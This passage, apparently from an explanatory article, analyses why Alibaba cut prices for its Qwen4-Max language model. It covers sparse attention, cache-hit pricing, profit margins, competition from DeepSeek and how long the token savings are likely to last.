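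In the smaller preview model, the indexer can select up to 512 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, so the layer attends to about 1 percent of a 200,000-token history. Once the history exceeds the limit, the work of attending to the selected tokens stops growing. Qwen4-Max may have a different limit.

Sparse attention could help explain why the price of cache hits fell so much. After a cache hit, the model still has to attend to the earlier text for each new token, and sparse attention reduces that computation. It probably reduces storage less, because the provider has to keep the whole history when the indexer might select any part of it.

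Actual savings may also be smaller than the design suggests. SemiAnalysis warns that theoretical sparsity is a poor predictor of real speed, which also depends on how long the index takes to build, how efficiently the hardware reads scattered memory, and how good the software is.

Better software can also lower costs. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen4-Max reduced model costs by 10 percent in one data-labelling application by optimising systems that support its own operation. This saving may not apply to ordinary customer requests.

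### Lower costs or thinner margins

A price cut can come from lower costs, a smaller profit margin or both. Suppose Alibaba spent $3 to produce a million output tokens with Qwen3.8-Max, which at the list price of $6 left a 50 percent margin. If Qwen4-Max is 25 percent cheaper to run, the cost drops to $2.25 and the margin at the new $4.50 price is still 50 percent. If it is only 10 percent cheaper, the cost is $2.70 and the margin shrinks to 40 percent.

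Serving costs alone do not explain the price cuts, because Qwen4-Max has the same design everywhere, but Alibaba cut input and output prices by 25 percent internationally and 17 percent in Beijing. If serving costs fell by 25 percent in both places, Alibaba's margin stayed about the same abroad and rose in Beijing. The larger international cut was at least partly a commercial decision to narrow the regional price gap.

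The old cache prices also suggest that Alibaba had room to cut. With Qwen3.8-Max, an implicit hit cost 8 cents more than an explicit one, although both saved Alibaba the same kind of computing. Removing that difference accounts for nearly half of the cut in the implicit caching price. The difference wasn't necessarily all profit, since some of it may have paid for storage, which Alibaba doesn't charge for separately with implicit caching.

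Competition gave Alibaba a reason to lower its prices even if its own costs didn't fall. Entrepreneur's *Alibaba Unveils Biggest Qwen Model; DeepSeek Drives AI Costs Lower* reports that DeepSeek charged $0.0028 per million cached tokens for V4-Flash. Qwen3.8-Max charged 89 times as much for an implicit cache hit, and Qwen4-Max still charges 27 times as much. Alibaba didn't have to match DeepSeek's price, because V4-Flash is a low-cost model and Qwen4-Max is a flagship, but the gap mattered on long agent tasks. Shen also linked Alibaba's temporary price cut in June to intense rivalry between American and Chinese AI companies.

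Cheaper computing could plausibly explain most or all of the 25 percent cut. The 70 percent cut for cache hits is harder to explain by design alone, and is probably due more to competition and the high starting price.

### Which saving is likely to last

The token saving comes from how the model works, so it doesn't depend on the price list. If Alibaba restored all its old international prices, an average Work360 task would still cost 24 percent less than with Qwen3.8-Max at Xhigh, or 35 percent less at High. The token saving would also lower the bill of a customer who buys through a reseller at a different price.

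The rest of the saving depends heavily on the price of cache hits. If Alibaba raised only that price, back to $0.25, the average task would cost about $3.00 at Xhigh instead of $1.67, or $2.43 at High. The total fall since Qwen3.8-Max would shrink from 62 percent to 32 percent at Xhigh or 45 percent at High.

Other Qwen prices have moved in both directions. Alibaba Cloud lists a limited-time 20 percent discount on Qwen3.7-Plus. For requests of up to 32,000 tokens, its prices for the small Flash models rose, with input going from 0.2 yuan per million tokens for Qwen3.7-Flash to 0.8 yuan for Qwen3.8-Flash. Competition makes price increases riskier for Alibaba because customers can move to another company's model, although switching takes time and money.

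The token saving also lasts only while Alibaba offers this version of the model and the customer keeps similar settings. Without the weights, customers can't keep a copy if the company withdraws or replaces the model. A successor could use more tokens, as Qwen3.8-Max did when it replaced Qwen3.7-Max.
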